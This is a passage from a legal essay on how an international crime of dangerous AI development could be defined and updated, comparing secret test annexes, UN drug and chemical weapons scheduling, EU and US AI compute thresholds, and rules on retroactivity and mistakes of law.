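In 2005, security staff in Vienna made Gottfried Heinrich leave a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of banned items was in an annex that the EU had left unpublished to protect aviation security. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Heinrich* (2009) that the unpublished annex could not impose obligations on passengers. A developer facing prison under an unpublished annex would have an even stronger complaint. The German court likewise accepts a reference only if the other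 rule has already been properly published.

Supporters could reply that the questions are only evidence, and that drivers need to know the legal alcohol limit but not how the breathalyser is wired. This reply is good if the public part of the annex lets a developer predict the official result.

Suppose the annex bans any model that correctly answers more than 60% of 200 secret questions about making pathogens. A careful developer writes 200 similar questions and tests the model before finishing it. Even if both sets were random samples from the same large pool, a model able to answer 60% of the pool would score between about 53% and 67% on most sets of that size. The developer's questions might also be easier or harder than the official ones. A model could therefore score below 60% on the developer's test and above 60% on the official one. Near the limit, whether the developer had committed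 a crime would depend on which questions were in the secret set.

States could reduce this problem by prosecuting only when a model scored far above the limit. The defendant's lawyers would still need to see the questions to argue that the test was flawed. In 2008 judges at the International Criminal Court halted the case against Thomas Lubanga for several months because the prosecutor held documents that might have helped the defence but had promised the United Nations and others to keep them confidential. An AI trial could stop for the same reason unless states agreed beforehand to show the questions to defence lawyers, perhaps in a secure room.

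The safest solution is to keep the secret test out of the definition of the crime. An agency could test the model, tell the developer in writing that the model had failed, and order the developer not to release it or train it further. The crime would be knowingly disobeying the order. The German food statute in the pork case also punishes people who disobey certain official orders. The developer would have clear personal notice without seeing the test questions, but a court should still be able to review the order.

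The drawback is that nobody would be guilty of creating the model. States could fill most of that gap with the public compute limit. A developer who wanted to exceed it would have to apply for authorisation and submit the model for testing at agreed stages. Anyone who trained a large model in secret would be guilty of exceeding the limit, while a developer who applied and then failed the test would be guilty only if they ignored the order to stop. These rules would still not catch a developer who trained a dangerous model below the limit until the agency found it.

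### Can states consent in advance?

National judges worry about whether another body has the authority to define a crime because they think a parliament should decide what is criminal. International law has no parliament and usually relies on the consent of states instead. Supporters of an annex that the Assembly can change would therefore argue that states consented to the procedure for changing it by ratifying the crime.

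But the German and South African legislatures also consented in advance when they voted for statutes that let a minister decide what was criminal, and the judges still found the delegation too broad. If a parliament cannot let a minister freely decide what is a crime, it is hard to see why consenting to a treaty should allow it to let a foreign assembly do so.

Defenders of the annex can point to an important difference, which is that each member state can argue and vote against a change in the Assembly, whereas a parliament has no seat in a ministry. States can also give up their own rights by treaty. But the principle of legality protects individuals as well as governments, including the developer who would go to prison, and a government's vote in The Hague does not show that its parliament considered the new crime.

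The British case *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010) concerned advance consent to a list made by another body. Britain had agreed in the United Nations Charter to carry out binding decisions of the Security Council, and in 1946 Parliament gave ministers a general power to do so. The Treasury later used this power to freeze the assets of everyone on the Council's list of people linked to Al-Qaida and the Taliban. Anyone who gave them money without a licence could go to prison. The UK Supreme Court quashed the automatic freeze because people on the list had no effective way to challenge it in court. The general words of the 1946 Act did not authorise such a serious interference with their rights, even though Britain had an international duty to apply the list.

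Consent in advance should be enough for a change that a parliament could foresee when it approved the treaty, such as moving a compute limit within a stated range. States should have to ratify the addition of a new kind of conduct separately. Otherwise, the Assembly could add distillation, or publishing research on training methods, to an annex that had covered only large training runs, and a parliament that had approved the original crime would have had no fair chance to consider whether people should be imprisoned for those acts.

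A government that disliked a new limit could leave the Rome Statute, but under Article 127 its withdrawal would take effect only after a year. Its developers could face prosecution in the meantime, so advance consent would be more convincing if each state also had a short period to reject a change.

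## Treaty lists that are updated without a new treaty

The United Nations drug conventions and the Chemical Weapons Convention, two older treaty systems, contain lists that states can change without ratifying anything, and they show what happens when a state objects to a change. People can go to prison for handling the substances on these lists, but national courts try them under national law.

### Drugs: a vote in Vienna

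Two treaties list most internationally controlled drugs. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and synthetic cannabinoids. Under both, the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses a substance and recommends whether and how to control it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, then votes.

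WHO's expert committee met from 20 to 22 October 2025 and recommended listing three more substances. Two were nitazenes, synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl, and the third was MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid. The Commission considered them on 10 March 2026 (UN Web TV, *CND69*, 2026). A United Nations transcript of the meeting records 48 votes for listing the first nitazene, with Qatar abstaining, 49 for each of the other two substances, and none against any of the three.

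The 1961 treaty requires only a majority of the members voting, so 25 of those 49 states could have listed a nitazene for the whole world. The 1971 treaty requires two-thirds of the full Commission, or 36 votes. *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026), a notice from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, reports that the Secretary-General informed governments on 29 May. International control of the nitazenes began that day, about seven months after the experts met. Control of the cannabinoid began on 25 November, because the 1971 treaty gives states 180 days to prepare.

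A government can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a listing. The Council may reverse it, but the listing generally stays in force during the review. The 1971 treaty also lets a state declare within the 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying the full controls, but the state must still apply basic controls and punish people who break them.

The Commission's vote does not by itself create criminal liability everywhere. The 1961 treaty requires its members to punish intentional dealing in listed drugs, with prison for serious offences, but leaves them to define and prosecute those offences under their own law. American law requires the Attorney General to issue an order controlling a newly listed narcotic. In Britain, both Houses of Parliament must normally approve an order adding a drug. The European Union's law on drug trafficking defines a drug partly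 by reference to the two conventions, so the vote changes what EU countries must treat as a crime. European Commission (2025) therefore proposed a common EU position before the March session.

Seven months is quick for a treaty system, but the lists were still years behind the market. Laboratories had first reported MDMB-FUBINACA in 2015 and the two nitazenes in 2021 and 2023. The UN drugs office has recorded 1,444 new psychoactive substances (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session*, 2026), so listing them one by one can never catch up. China told the Commission that it had already banned nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids by category. Category bans work for drugs because chemists can define a category by the structure its members share, but dangerous AI models have no known shared structure.

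WHO could also compare the nitazenes with morphine and fentanyl in laboratory tests and point to confirmed deaths. An AI agency would lack this kind of evidence, and if it were trying to stop a system before it killed anyone, it would have no deaths to cite.

The division of work between experts and governments would transfer more easily to an AI treaty. Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission can reject a WHO recommendation but cannot substitute a listing of its own. When WHO recommended in the same round that coca leaf's listing stay unchanged, the Commission did not need to vote. An AI treaty could require an expert finding before states lowered a compute limit, which would make it harder for a majority to use the limit against a rival's AI industry.

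### Chemicals: a procedure that one objection can slow down

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Article XV of the Convention provides a simplified procedure for changing the schedules:

1. A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that administers the Convention.
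2. The Director-General evaluates it within 60 days and informs all members.
3. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends adopting or rejecting it within another 90 days.
4. If no member objects to the recommendation within 90 days, it becomes final. If any member objects, the Conference of all members decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.
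5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

States did not add a chemical for more than twenty years, according to Chemistry World. Then, in March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that on 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1.

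Russia objected to the first proposal and made its own. That proposal also met an objection, according to OPCW (2019), and Russia submitted a modified version after talks with the other three governments. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position on the first proposal once the others had accepted its alternative. The Conference approved both proposals without a vote on 27 November 2019, Fox News reported. Together they added Novichoks and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates, as Costanzi Research explains. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), almost 20 months after the first proposal.

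A single objection therefore delays a change and gives the objector some bargaining power, but it is not a veto. Two-thirds of the members voting could have approved the change over Russia's objection, and it would then have bound Russia too, because a state cannot stay in the Convention and opt out of one chemical.

The Convention's ban on chemical weapons does not depend on the schedules, which limited the damage from the delay. Article II covers any toxic chemical unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity suit that purpose. In September 2018, before any state had formally proposed listing Novichoks, British prosecutors charged two Russian men under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 with using and possessing one. Listing mainly added supervision by requiring states to declare relevant facilities and accept inspections. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties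 on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out these requirements before the change took effect. Laboratories could still make very small amounts for medical and protective research.

An AI treaty could work the same way, with a frequently updated compute limit determining which projects needed inspection and the developer's intent determining whether a crime had been committed. But there are many more innocent reasons to train a large model than to make a nerve agent. An offence based on purpose alone would not cover a company that trains a dangerous model for profit, so states would probably also want to punish people for exceeding the limit.

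The Convention leaves punishment to its member states. Article VII requires each state to make the banned activities a crime for anyone on its territory and for its own nationals abroad, so a chemist cannot escape the ban by renting a laboratory in another country. An AI treaty would need the same rule for developers who rent foreign data centres.

### Updating clauses in AI laws and drafts

The If Anyone Builds It draft contains the quickest way to change an AI limit. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of a new agency could immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of the chip clusters that states must monitor, and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it.

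That council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto over these changes. If the members could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. Ten members would make a quorum, so six states could approve a limit that every party would have to enforce. An exemption, such as one for a medical system, would require two-thirds of the council, so allowing a project would be harder than banning one.

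In their fuller version of the agreement, Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only the United States and China and add other powerful states as needed. They reason, correctly, that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change. But two governments could then decide what Japan must forbid its own engineers to do, and Japan's only consent would be its decision to join.

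The European Union's AI Act gives elected politicians more control. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though developers can try to rebut this. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend the threshold to reflect advances such as more efficient algorithms and hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act (a rule made under powers granted by an EU law). The European Parliament or the member governments then have three months to block the change, and either can extend that to six. A company that breaches its duties under this part of the Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act does not provide for prison sentences.

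The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Hawley, would leave more of the decision to lawmakers. The energy secretary could propose replacing the 10²⁶ threshold, but the new definition would take effect only after both houses of Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and the resolution became law. This is about as hard as passing a new statute. The secretary would have to send Congress an updated plan every year that accounted for more efficient algorithms, but could not act on it alone. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day and no prison term.

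California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the act's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. The act is enforced through civil penalties.

These clauses also differ in whether the number is expected to rise or fall. Maldonado wants the definition to keep covering only a small group of leading models, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, which supports raising or replacing the threshold. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the limit will have to keep falling. A clause that only requires officials to keep the number up to date would let them move it in either direction. For a criminal limit, the legislature should specify whether the number tracks the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger.

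The Sanders bill raises a different question about updating, because an agency's progress would determine when one of its bans ended. Stan reports that the pause on advanced AI would last until the new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department. Since the bill punishes violations of the pause with prison, developers would need to know the exact day the pause ended. An official notice would settle that date better than an argument about whether the department was fully staffed.

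ControlAI's British draft would let ministers add new "precursor skills" by regulations that both Houses of Parliament had to approve. Ministers could also add research goals to the draft's list of "accelerants", and anyone who intentionally pursued a listed goal could go to prison for life.

The drafters apparently meant both Houses to approve new accelerants too, but the clause requiring approval cites the wrong subsection. It refers to regulations under section 6(5), which is the clause itself, while the power to add accelerants is in section 6(4). Read literally, the clause leaves new accelerants under the draft's default procedure, in which regulations stand unless either House votes against them. The House of Commons last rejected regulations in this way in 1979. A minister could therefore create an offence carrying a life sentence without any vote.

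### Speed against consent

The table compares how easily officials could change each list or threshold and who could stop them.

| List or threshold | Time needed for a change | Who can stop it | Prison for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN drug schedules | 7 to 13 months from expert meeting to control, in the latest round | A majority in the Commission, or more than a third under the 1971 treaty; later, the Economic and Social Council | Yes, under national law |
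| Chemical weapons schedules | Almost 20 months for Novichoks | More than a third of the members voting, after an objection | Yes, under national law |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | None in an emergency | The Executive Council, after 30 days | Each state decides |
| EU AI Act | 3 to 6 months after the Commission acts | The European Parliament or member governments | No |
| U.S. Senate bill | As long as a new law | Either house of Congress, or a presidential veto | No |
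| California's SB 53 | As long as a new law | Either house of the legislature, or the governor's veto | No |
| ControlAI draft | Possibly weeks | Either House of Parliament | Yes, up to life |

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, it falls by about a third in seven months and by about two-thirds in 20 months. Even the chemical procedure would keep a limit reasonably current if states set it with some margin, and it would be far quicker than the weapons amendments to the Rome Statute, which took eleven years. The case for letting one official change a criminal limit overnight rests on sudden discoveries, such as a training method that cuts the necessary compute to a hundredth.

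In an emergency of that kind, officials need to stop a few projects, which they can do without redefining a crime for everyone. The ControlAI draft would let a minister order a particular developer to stop an activity for up to six months. The order would state the evidence and the systems concerned, and a developer who disobeyed it could receive up to two years in prison. An international agency could likewise require governments to halt certain projects at once, while the general criminal limit would change only after a council had voted and states had had time to object.

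### A treaty for the list and a court for the gravest cases

Drafters could also keep the list out of the Rome Statute. An AI treaty would contain the limits and the procedure for updating them, and would oblige each member to punish breaches under its own law. A separate article of the Statute would define one narrow crime without referring to the list. The If Anyone Builds It draft hints at this two-level arrangement. It requires states to punish forbidden research with penalties that are proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter, and the crime suggested in its footnote would be the international level.

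Suppose the treaty's council lowers the limit from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Norway changes its law to match, and a Norwegian engineer then knowingly trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A Norwegian court would try the engineer, who might face two years in prison, and the International Criminal Court would have no role. It could step in if an executive secretly trained a model a hundred times larger to build superintelligence, after the treaty's agency had ordered the company to stop, and if national authorities were unwilling or unable to prosecute.

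This arrangement would keep most of the legal difficulties of a changing annex out of the Statute. A new limit would not alter any international crime, so the question of whether the Assembly of States Parties has the power to alter one would not arise. Each country would add the limit to its criminal law as its constitution allows. Germany's parliament might have to approve more of the detail than Britain's.

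The two levels could also have different members. The United States and China are not parties to the Rome Statute, but both belong to the drug and chemical weapons conventions, and both voted for all three drug listings in March. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, while the Court has 125. An AI treaty with its own list could bind the two countries that matter most even if neither ever accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

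The international crime would still need a definition of superintelligence or of some similar danger, with all the problems of such definitions. But drafters could write it narrowly, because if national law already punished anyone who exceeded the compute limit, the Statute would not have to cover doubtful cases. The people it did cover would have little reason to claim they had no warning.

The Court's history offers some support for dividing the work this way. In 1989, Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of an international criminal court, largely because it wanted help in prosecuting drug traffickers, and raised it at the United Nations. The states that met in Rome nine years later left drug trafficking out of the Statute and recommended that a later conference consider it, but they have not added it since. National courts continue to try traffickers under the drug conventions. This suggests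 that the lower level can work by itself, but also that states might adopt an AI treaty and never create the international crime.

Critics would object that penalties would then differ between states. Under the bills now in circulation, an American engineer could face up to 20 years in prison, while a British colleague on the same project could face life. Such gaps can be even wider in drug law. Singapore and Portugal both voted for the three new listings, but trafficking more than 15 grams of pure heroin carries the death penalty under Singapore's law, while Portugal's law normally sets a sentence of four to twelve years for trafficking.

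These differences would not breach the principle of legality, because each engineer could look up the penalty in advance, but they would matter more for deterrence. A company can often choose where to train a model, and it would have a reason to choose the member country with the weakest law. If that country imposed only a fine of $1 million a day, a 90-day training run would cost an extra $90 million, which a company spending $1 billion on the project might well pay.

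States could narrow the gap by agreeing on how low the maximum sentence can be. EU law on drug trafficking requires member states to set a maximum of at least five to ten years for the most serious cases. Such a requirement would not force prosecutors to bring charges or judges to impose long sentences, but it would prevent a country from openly offering developers a small fine. Requiring states to punish their own nationals for acts abroad would also help, because an American executive could not avoid American law by training the model elsewhere.

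A lenient national trial could also prevent an international one. Article 20(3) of the Rome Statute generally bars the Court from retrying someone for conduct that another court has already tried. The main exceptions are trials meant to shield the accused and proceedings that were not independent or impartial and were inconsistent with an intent to bring the accused to justice. The article lists the crimes it covers, and states would presumably add the AI crime to the list, as they did with aggression.

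Suppose a national court then fined an executive for exceeding the compute limit, and investigators later found messages showing that the executive had meant to build superintelligence. If the trial had been honest, the Court probably could not try the executive for the graver crime, because the charge would concern the same training run. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring members to make the graver crime an offence in their own law, with a high maximum sentence, and to look for evidence of intent to build superintelligence before imposing only a fine.

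## Which version of a threshold applies when it changes

If states revise a compute limit every year or two, it could change during a training run and again before the developer's trial ends. The case against Abd-Al-Rahman, for example, took more than five years from his surrender in June 2020 to his conviction. Under the Rome Statute, which version applies depends largely on whether the limit has gone down or up.

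### The Statute's rules on time

Article 11 of the Rome Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction only over crimes committed after the Statute came into force on 1 July 2002. For a state that joins later, jurisdiction normally starts on the day the Statute takes effect for that state. Article 24(1) rules out criminal responsibility under the Statute for conduct before it came into force.

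Read literally, these rules would not protect an AI developer from a new crime, because both refer to the date the Statute took effect, not the date of a later amendment. Suppose an AI crime took effect in 2030 and a prosecutor charged someone over a training run in 2028. Because the run took place after the Statute took effect in July 2002, the developer would have to rely on the ban on retroactive crimes in Article 22(1). Drafters could avoid any argument over this by giving the AI crime its own starting date, as states did for aggression.

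Under Article 24(2) of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute, if the law applicable to a case changes before final judgment, the judges must apply the version more favourable to the person "being investigated, prosecuted or convicted". Someone who has been convicted but is still appealing can therefore benefit.

### A limit that falls during a training run

Suppose the Statute bans "training a model using more computation than the limit in the Annex" without authorisation. A company starts a run on 1 January, when the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit drops to 10²⁵ on 1 March, and the run ends on 31 May, having used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rate is constant, the run uses about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day, which is almost 2 × 10²⁵ before March and another 3 × 10²⁵ from then on.

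The work in January and February cannot be a crime. Continuing in March is new conduct in the ordinary sense, because the company could have stopped the run, but it may not be the conduct the article forbids. The company's lawyer could argue that the run passed 10²⁵ on 31 January, when that was lawful, and that a run cannot pass the same total twice. The prosecutor would answer that the company was "using more" than the limit as long as it kept training. If the judges found the wording ambiguous, Article 22(2) would require them to acquit.

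The prosecutor might instead treat the whole run as one continuing offence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the Convention* (2024) discusses *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), in which Czech courts applied a new offence of abusing a household member to abuse that had begun before the offence existed. The European Court accepted this, but the earlier abuse had been punishable under the old law. The company's early training was not punishable when it took place, so *Rohlena* helps the prosecutor little.

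Treating the run as a single act could even help the defence, because the law would then have changed during the act and the company could claim the January limit under Article 24(2) as the more favourable one. Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) deals with a similar problem by applying the penalty in force when the act ends, but the Rome Statute has no such rule.

The prosecutor's best approach would be to charge only the training after 1 March and count the earlier computation as a background fact. *Achour v. France* (2006), which the guide also covers, offers some support. France had extended the period in which an earlier conviction counts against a repeat offender from five years to ten. Achour argued that his old conviction should no longer count, but the European Court let France apply the longer period because he had committed his new offence after the change. He could have avoided the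 heavier sentence by not reoffending, and the company could have stopped on 1 March. But Achour's earlier act was a crime, while the company's earlier work was lawful, and stopping would have meant abandoning work that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

In this example, the training after 1 March passes 10²⁵ FLOP by itself on 31 March, so counting the earlier training changes only the date of the crime. If the run had ended at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting the earlier training would decide the case, because only about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have come after the change. Counting all the training fits the purpose of the ban better, since any danger comes from the finished model. Drafters who want that result should write it into the article.

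A fair notice period has to give developers time to learn of the new limit and act on it. A large company can learn of it in a day or two, but finishing a run takes longer. A 90-day period starting on 1 March would expire on 30 May, the day before this run ended. The 180 days that states get under the 1971 drug convention would be enough.

However, giving everyone 180 days would largely defeat the purpose of lowering the limit. A company with 100,000 H100 chips running at the speed DeepSeek achieved could complete a new run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 34 days, so it could complete five during the notice period. The 180-day period should therefore cover only runs that started before states announced the change.

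### *Scoppola* and the milder law

In September 1999 Franco Scoppola, an Italian, killed his wife and injured one of his sons. The maximum sentence was life imprisonment, but from January 2000 a new law reduced it to 30 years for defendants who accepted a simplified trial, as he did. A judge in Rome sentenced him to 30 years on 24 November 2000. On the same day, a government decree restored life imprisonment for defendants convicted of several crimes, and an appeal court applied it to him in 2002. According to the judgment as reproduced in HRRS's *Scoppola v. Italien Nr. 2* (2011), the hearing in Rome began at 10.19 a.m., and the official gazette that publishes new decrees came out that afternoon. To make clear which version applies, a new compute limit should take effect at a stated hour, some time after publication.

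In *Scoppola v Italy (No 2)* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention entitles defendants to the benefit of a milder law passed after the offence, reversing its earlier position. National courts must apply whichever version in force between the offence and the final judgment is most favourable to the defendant. The Court reasoned that a state should not impose a penalty it now considers excessive. In *Parmak and Bakır v Turkey* (2019), the Court applied the same principle to the definition of offences.

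Scoppola benefited from the 30-year rule even though it did not exist when he killed his wife and no longer covered him by the time of his appeal. If an AI limit rose for three months and then fell again, developers awaiting trial could likewise claim the benefit of the highest limit.

Some national systems make an exception for temporary laws. Under section 2(4) of the German code, a law intended to apply only for a fixed time normally still governs acts committed while it was in force, even after it expires. Italy also has an exception for "exceptional and temporary" laws. Without such a rule, people could safely break a temporary ban in its last months, knowing it would expire before their trial.

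The Rome Statute has no exception like the German one. If an emergency limit lapsed after 30 days, as the If Anyone Builds It draft allows, the Court would probably have to acquit everyone who had broken it, since no trial could finish that quickly. An ordinary limit would be harder to fit within the German exception, because states would expect to revise it but would not set an end date.

### A changed law or a changed fact?

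Now suppose that a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2030, when the limit is 10²⁵. In 2031 safety methods improve, and the Assembly raises the limit to 10²⁶ while the company's chief executive is on trial. The executive asks for an acquittal under Article 24(2). The prosecutor could reply as follows:

1. Article 24(2) applies only if the law has changed.
2. The law is the article that forbids training above the limit in the Annex, and states have not changed that article.
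3. The limit records how much training is dangerous with the safety methods of the day, which is a matter of fact.
4. The Assembly raised the limit because those methods had improved, not because it had come to think the 2030 run acceptable.
5. The executive is therefore still guilty.

The best authority for this argument is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (2022). Tommy Mørck Jensen, a Dane, had joined Kurdish fighters against the Islamic State group in Syria. Danish law made it a crime to enter without permission any conflict zone on a ministerial list, which included al-Raqqa district. The minister removed the district in July 2019 because the group no longer held territory in Syria. Seven weeks later, Denmark's Supreme Court upheld Mørck Jensen's six-month sentence. Danish law normally gives defendants the benefit of a milder new rule, but not when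 the old one lapsed because of "extrinsic circumstances irrelevant to the issue of guilt". The European Court found no violation, since the penal code had stayed the same and only the situation in Syria had changed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-544/23* (2025) reached the opposite result for a much smaller offence. In 2015 Slovak authorities fined the driver of a concrete lorry €200 because the lorry's tachograph, which records driving times, was overdue for inspection. In 2020 the EU allowed its members to exempt such lorries from carrying tachographs, and Slovakia did so while the driver's appeal was pending. According to eucrim, the driver and his company relied on a dynamic reference to EU rules in Slovak law. The court held that the milder rule applies when a change reflects a new position on whether to punish the conduct, and found that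 Slovakia's change did. ACA-Europe's *Follow-up decisions* (2026) reports that Slovakia's Supreme Administrative Court upheld the appeal in February 2026, more than ten years after the offence.

The third premise of the prosecutor's argument is the weakest. Setting a limit requires evidence about danger and a decision about how much risk to accept, so two assemblies with the same evidence could reasonably choose different numbers. The prosecutor would also have trouble consistently treating the limit as a fact, because a developer who did not know that it had fallen would then have made a mistake of fact, which would often lead to an acquittal.

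The fourth premise depends on why the Assembly raised the limit. If new research had shown that models of this size were never dangerous, the change would look more like the one in Slovakia. Some member states might vote for the higher limit because safety methods had improved, and others because they thought the old limit had always been too strict. A person's guilt should not depend on judges working out which reason prevailed.

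The executive has the better argument under the present text. *Mørck Jensen* shows that human rights law permits an exception for changed circumstances, but Denmark had written that exception into its code, and Article 24(2) contains none. The result is still uncomfortable, because the executive may have created a real danger in 2030 and would escape punishment only because others later found ways to reduce it. This reading would also give defendants a reason to delay their trials whenever they expected the limit to rise.

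### Developers who got the limit wrong

Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it negates the mental element of the crime. A mistake about whether a type of conduct is a crime within the Court's jurisdiction is no excuse, but other mistakes of law can be if they negate the mental element. These rules are hard to apply to a technical threshold. Consider three engineers who all exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP while believing that they are below it:

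- Anna's software fails to count some of the chips. It reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵.
- Ben knows that his chips performed 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in an 8-bit format, but wrongly thinks that each counts as half an operation.
- Carla knows that her run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but has last year's Annex, in which the limit was 10²⁶.

Anna made a mistake of fact and Carla a mistake of law. Ben also misunderstood a legal rule, but like Anna he ended up with the wrong total. If the crime requires knowledge that the run exceeded the limit, all three lacked that knowledge and should go free. If it requires only knowledge of how much computation the run used, Carla is guilty and Anna is not. Ben's guilt would depend on whether "how much" means the number of operations or the total under the official counting rules. The distinction between fact and law would be even less clear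 if Ben had used an official calculator with an old conversion rule built in, since he might never have seen the rule he got wrong.

Requiring knowledge of the limit is fair to Carla but rewards companies that never check the Annex. An AI article could address this by applying a test from Article 28 of the Statute to changes in the limit. Under that article, a civilian superior can be responsible for subordinates' crimes after having "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. An executive who ignored repeated official notices would be guilty, but Carla would not be if she had just missed a change. Drafters could expect more of Carla's employer, because courts already expect professionals to take legal advice.

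Suppose instead that Carla had asked the agency, and an official had told her in writing that the old limit still applied to her run. Under section 17 of the German code, a person who could not have avoided a mistake about the law acts without guilt. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a protest leader's conviction for demonstrating "near" a courthouse because the police had told him where he could stand. The Rome Statute has no express defence of this kind. Article 31(3) allows the Court to recognise further defences, including ones drawn from general principles of national law, but Carla could not know in advance that it would recognise this one.

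An engineer who followed a government's orders and exceeded the limit might have a defence under Article 33. The defence requires that the engineer had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and that the order was not manifestly unlawful. However, Article 33(2) treats every order to commit a crime against humanity as manifestly unlawful. If states made AI development a crime against humanity, as the footnote in *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, the defence would be unavailable even to an engineer whose only mistake was in how to count 8-bit operations.

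### Transitional clauses

Drafters could settle many of these disputes in advance with a clause such as this:

> A lower limit applies to training that begins after its publication. Training already under way may continue for up to 180 days if the developer reports it within 14 days and does not enlarge it. If the Assembly raises the limit because circumstances have changed, it may decide that earlier breaches remain punishable.

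The first sentence makes a new limit apply only to future conduct. It leaves unclear whether the limit covers unfinished runs, so the second sentence adds a grace period. The company that started training on 1 January could continue until 28 August if it reported the run. The drawback is that it could lawfully finish training a model with five times the computation now allowed, unless officials ordered it to stop.

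The last sentence is a saving clause, which preserves liability for past breaches. American federal law has had a general one since 1871, so repealing a criminal statute does not normally end the liability of people who broke it earlier. For the International Criminal Court, the clause would have to be in the Statute itself, because an Assembly decision could not override Article 24(2).

Even then, a saving clause might conflict with human rights law. In 2007 France's Court of Cassation ruled that judges could not refuse to apply a milder law retroactively merely because the legislature had expressly said not to. It relied partly on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose rule on lighter penalties has no exceptions. The clause would be easiest to defend if it applied only when a limit changed because circumstances had changed, as in *Mørck Jensen*, and if the Assembly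 had to publish its reasons when it raised the limit. Judges could then check whether states did so because safety methods had improved or because they had changed their minds about the original ban.

Advance rulings would help developers who were unsure how a limit applied to them. A company would describe a planned run, and the agency would answer in writing whether the run was allowed. The article could treat a favourable answer as authorisation until a stated date, even if the agency had made a mistake, provided the company had described the run truthfully. Carla would then need no special defence, because the crime covers only unauthorised training. Denmark's travel ban similarly let people with a good reason to enter a listed zone apply for permission first.

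The main danger is that a government might use generous rulings to protect its own AI companies. An international agency should therefore issue the rulings, or at least have the power to withdraw a national ruling for future work. If it withdrew a ruling during a training run, the developer should get the same grace period as when the limit falls.

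## Gravity thresholds and cases where no harm has occurred

A company that trains a model without an advance ruling may exceed a compute limit by a few per cent and harm nobody. The Rome Statute allows two ways to keep its staff out of the International Criminal Court. States can make seriousness part of the definition of the crime, so that the prosecution must prove it at trial beyond reasonable doubt, or the judges can decide under Article 17(1)(d) that the case is not grave enough for the Court to hear, even if the conduct meets the definition.

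An accused person whose conduct falls short of the definition has not committed the crime, but one whose case is not grave enough under Article 17 may well have. A national court can still try that person, because the article restricts only the International Criminal Court. The accused can also normally challenge gravity only once, no later than the start of the trial, so the judges have to assess the case largely as the prosecutor alleges it.

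### Seriousness as part of the definition

Under Article 8 *bis*, an act of aggression leads to criminal liability only if "by its character, gravity and scale" it is a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter. When states adopted this definition in 2010, they recorded their understanding that none of the three components could satisfy the test alone. A patrol that crosses a border and fires a few shots may break the Charter without making anyone guilty of aggression. The Elements of Crimes require that the accused leader knew the facts that made the violation manifest, but not that the leader considered it manifest.

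Drafters could likewise limit an AI crime to a "manifest" breach of a training limit. That would probably protect a company that exceeded the limit by 5%, but lawyers could not say in advance whether it would protect one that exceeded it by 50%. The word is also ambiguous, since it can mean serious or obvious. A training run at twenty times the limit would be a serious breach, but it might not be an obvious one if its legality depended on a disputed rule for counting 8-bit operations.

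Article 8(1) contains a weaker qualifier, giving the Court jurisdiction over war crimes "in particular when committed as part of a plan or policy" or on a large scale. Because of the words "in particular", the prosecutor can still charge a soldier who murders one prisoner on impulse. The clause guides the Court towards organised and large-scale crimes, but it does not entitle anyone to an acquittal. A similar clause for AI would do little to help a developer know whether a planned run was a crime.

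### Ecocide, a proposed crime of risk

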